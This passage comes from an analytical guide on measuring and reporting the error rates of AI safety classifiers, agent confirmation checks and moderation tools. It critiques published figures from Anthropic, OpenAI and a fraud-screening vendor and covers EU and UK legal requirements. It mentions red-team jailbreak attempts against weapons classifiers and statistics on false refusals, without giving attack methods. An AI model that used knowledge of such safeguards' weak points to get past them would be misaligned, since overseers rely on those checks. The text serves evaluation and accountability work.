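A false-alarm rate of 2.49% sounds tolerable, but each harmless action gives the model 23 chances to raise a false alarm, and one is enough to interrupt the user. If those errors were independent, 44% of harmless actions would trigger at least one. The measured figure was lower, which suggests that several false alarms often fell on the same action. (The per-rule rate also includes errors on hazardous actions, so the two figures don't cover quite the same cases.)

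Counting by rule made Jev's miss rate look higher than a user would find it, because the 768 hazardous actions broke about two rules each on average, and a model that overlooked one rule often caught the action under another. It had the opposite effect on false alarms, making their rate look lower than a user would find it.

The per-rule rate can also rank two models in the wrong order. With definitions only, OpenAI's Decisions API wrongly flagged more rules than Jev (2.70% against 2.49%) but interrupted fewer harmless actions (21.8% against 30.6%). Someone choosing a checker for a team of programmers should compare the interruption rates, because each interruption takes a person's time however many rules caused it. The per-rule results are still needed for rewriting the rules, since they show which ones cause false alarms.

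Beno counts a failed call on a hazardous action as a miss, which is stricter than the product's behaviour requires, because the product would ask the user for approval. The improvement from adding examples may be somewhat overstated, because the examples spell out distinctions that the people and models who produced the labels also used. As Beno acknowledges, some misses under the short definitions may have been reasonable, narrower readings of the rules.

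The choice of unit also affects intervals. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues' program refused none of 288 legitimate genome-editing plans. Treating the plans as independent trials puts the upper bound on its false-refusal rate at 1.03%. But all 288 came from three templates, and 280 differed only in the name of the gene. Counting each template as one trial raises the bound to 63%. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues publish both bounds, so readers can see how much the smaller one depends on the false assumption that the plans are independent.

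### Developers' published figures

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new version had a flag rate, defined as the proportion of queries refused, of 0.05% on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post about the same work, gives the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries".

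The flag rate is an upper limit on the false-alarm rate, because some of the flagged queries may have been hazardous. This holds as long as the classifiers are at least as likely to flag a hazardous query as a harmless one. For example, a flag rate of 0.05% produces 500 flags in a million queries. The false-alarm rate is 0.05% if none of the flagged queries are hazardous, and about 0.04% if 100 of them are.

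The flag rate also limits the number of hits, since 500 flags can't include more than 500 hazardous queries, but it doesn't limit the number of misses, which could be five or five thousand. Anthropic could estimate the false-alarm rate by having people read a sample of the flagged queries, but it would have to look for misses among the unflagged ones.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.05% per query, a person who sends 1,000 harmless queries has about a 39% chance of at least one refusal, if the errors are independent. In practice, a biologist who often asks about pathogens would probably get more refusals, and most other people would get fewer.

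Anthropic's post calls the 0.05% rate an 87% drop from the original classifiers' 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues' comparison of four systems gives 0.073% for the previous generation, a drop of about a third. Two intermediate designs had lower rates than the final version, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The final version may still be the best choice because it needs far less computing power than any of them, but readers need to know which earlier system the 87% drop is measured against.

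Cunningham and colleagues measure resistance to attack by the number of "high-risk vulnerabilities" per thousand attempts. An attack counted as one if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons. Red-teamers found one in about 198,000 attempts on the final version, or 0.005 per thousand. This is not a miss rate, because the attempts include every failed draft of an attack, and one successful method could be reused many times. The number of vulnerabilities is also small. One intermediate design had two in 226,000 attempts, and a system with the same underlying rate would show one or none in 198,000 nearly half the time, even if the attempts were independent.

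ChatGPT agent should ask the user before it takes certain actions, such as sending an email. OpenAI's July 2025 card for the agent reports that it asked before 91.0% of the relevant actions, a measure the card calls "confirmation recall". The card doesn't give a rate of unnecessary questions alongside this figure, which is a common omission, even though an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. The card may not reflect what OpenAI reports now.

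OpenAI adds that the true rate is higher, because many of the recorded failures were errors in the test. Without a count of those errors, a reader can't correct the 91.0%. In the same table, the agent passed 8 of 8 manual tests of whether it would share private data by mistake. From that count, a reader can calculate that the agent might still fail up to 31% of similar tests, if the tests were independent. The card also reports that the agent asked before 100.0% of financial transactions, but it doesn't state beside that figure how many there were, so a reader can't do the same calculation.

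### A fuller report

Tuzhykov's report on the fraud-screening service includes nearly every item in the first table. It defines which messages count as harmful, identifies the release, gives the number of cases, reports intervals and repeated runs, and records that no call failed. It also includes breakdowns of the results that change how a reader should understand the headline figure.

For example, two language models, Claude and Gemini, wrote nearly all the test cases. The service caught 93.6% of the harmful cases that Claude wrote and 89.5% of Gemini's, but only 19 of 28 (68%) from a third model, Qwen. Twenty-eight cases are too few to estimate the size of the gap reliably. Still, the gap suggests that the overall sensitivity may depend on the style of the test cases, and that the service might do worse on messages written by people.

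A report needs to describe the alarm threshold, as the results for gambling harm show. On English messages, the service gave every harmful case a higher risk score than every harmless one, so some threshold would have separated the two groups perfectly. But the service recommended action on only 85.6% of the harmful cases. A customer who saw only this rate might conclude that the service can't recognise the rest, when the error occurs in turning scores into recommendations.

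Tuzhykov also calculates precision at prevalences of 1%, 5% and 10%, using the pessimistic end of each interval. For social engineering at 1%, this lowers the share of flags that are correct from about 18% to 8%. A platform deciding how many reviewers to hire should probably plan for a figure between the two.

The report has gaps, most of which Tuzhykov points out. One person reviewed the labels, and the review removed 22 cases as ambiguous, which may have made the test easier. None of the cases were written by people. The test cases are available on request, but the service's answer to each one is not, because the vendor treats its responses as confidential. Other researchers therefore can't recalculate the intervals to allow for cases that resemble one another. Even so, a customer learns much more from this report than from the vendor's model card, which covers a different version and gives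 no false-alarm rate for harmless text.

### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services that moderate content automatically to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" at least once a year. Small companies are exempt unless they run a very large platform. Article 42 also requires very large platforms to break these indicators down by official EU language. Reporting results by group in this way can show when a tool works well in English but badly in Estonian, for example.

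Article 15 doesn't specify which error rate a service must give. A platform might report the share of its automated removals that it reverses after users appeal. That figure is closer to one minus precision than to a false-alarm rate. It leaves out wrongly removed posts that no one appealed and harmful posts that the tool missed, and a platform could lower it by making appeals harder.

The UK's Online Safety Act lets the regulator, Ofcom, order a service to use accredited technology to find terrorism content or child sexual abuse material. The technology must meet minimum standards of accuracy, which the government approves after advice from Ofcom. In December 2024, Ofcom began consulting on two ways to assess accuracy: an audit of the developer's evidence, or an audit combined with independent performance tests. The second option would give better evidence about error rates, since an auditor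 who only reads the developer's results can't discover hazards the developer left out of the test.

Ofcom's codes of practice also cover tools that compare uploaded images with known abuse images. Services should set these tools to strike "an appropriate balance between precision and recall". That standard covers both false alarms and missed images, but precision also depends on how common known abuse images are on each service.

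### A specimen statement

The statement below describes the tool in the running example, with invented details where the example had none. Nine-tenths of the test hazards are blatant, as in the earlier illustration of how an unrepresentative mix can mislead.

> Version 3.2 of the tool, with its alarm threshold set at 0.80, flags English messages that ask for help in making a weapon, including requests presented as fiction. It does not screen for threats, and general questions about how weapons work count as harmless. In September 2026, an outside laboratory tested it on 200 hazardous messages, which specialists wrote separately for the test, and 2,000 harmless messages from live traffic, which two people had read and agreed were harmless. The developer paid for the test but did not see the messages or their labels beforehand. The tool flagged 190 of the 200 hazardous messages (95%; 95% confidence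 interval 91.0% to 97.6%) and 20 of the 2,000 harmless ones (1.0%; 0.6% to 1.5%). It flagged 178 of 180 openly worded requests (99%; 96% to 99.9%) but only 12 of 20 indirect ones (60%; 36% to 81%). The intervals treat each message as an independent trial. The tool returned no result for one hazardous message and three harmless ones, which count as flags because the live service sends messages without a result to reviewers. Among the last 100,000 live messages, the tool flagged 1,094, and reviewers confirmed 95 of these (8.7%) as hazardous. If the tool catches real hazards as often as test hazards, about 100 of the 100,000 messages were hazardous and it missed about five. If 60% of real hazards are worded indirectly, it missed about 31. Nobody has tested how often it misses messages from people trying to evade it.
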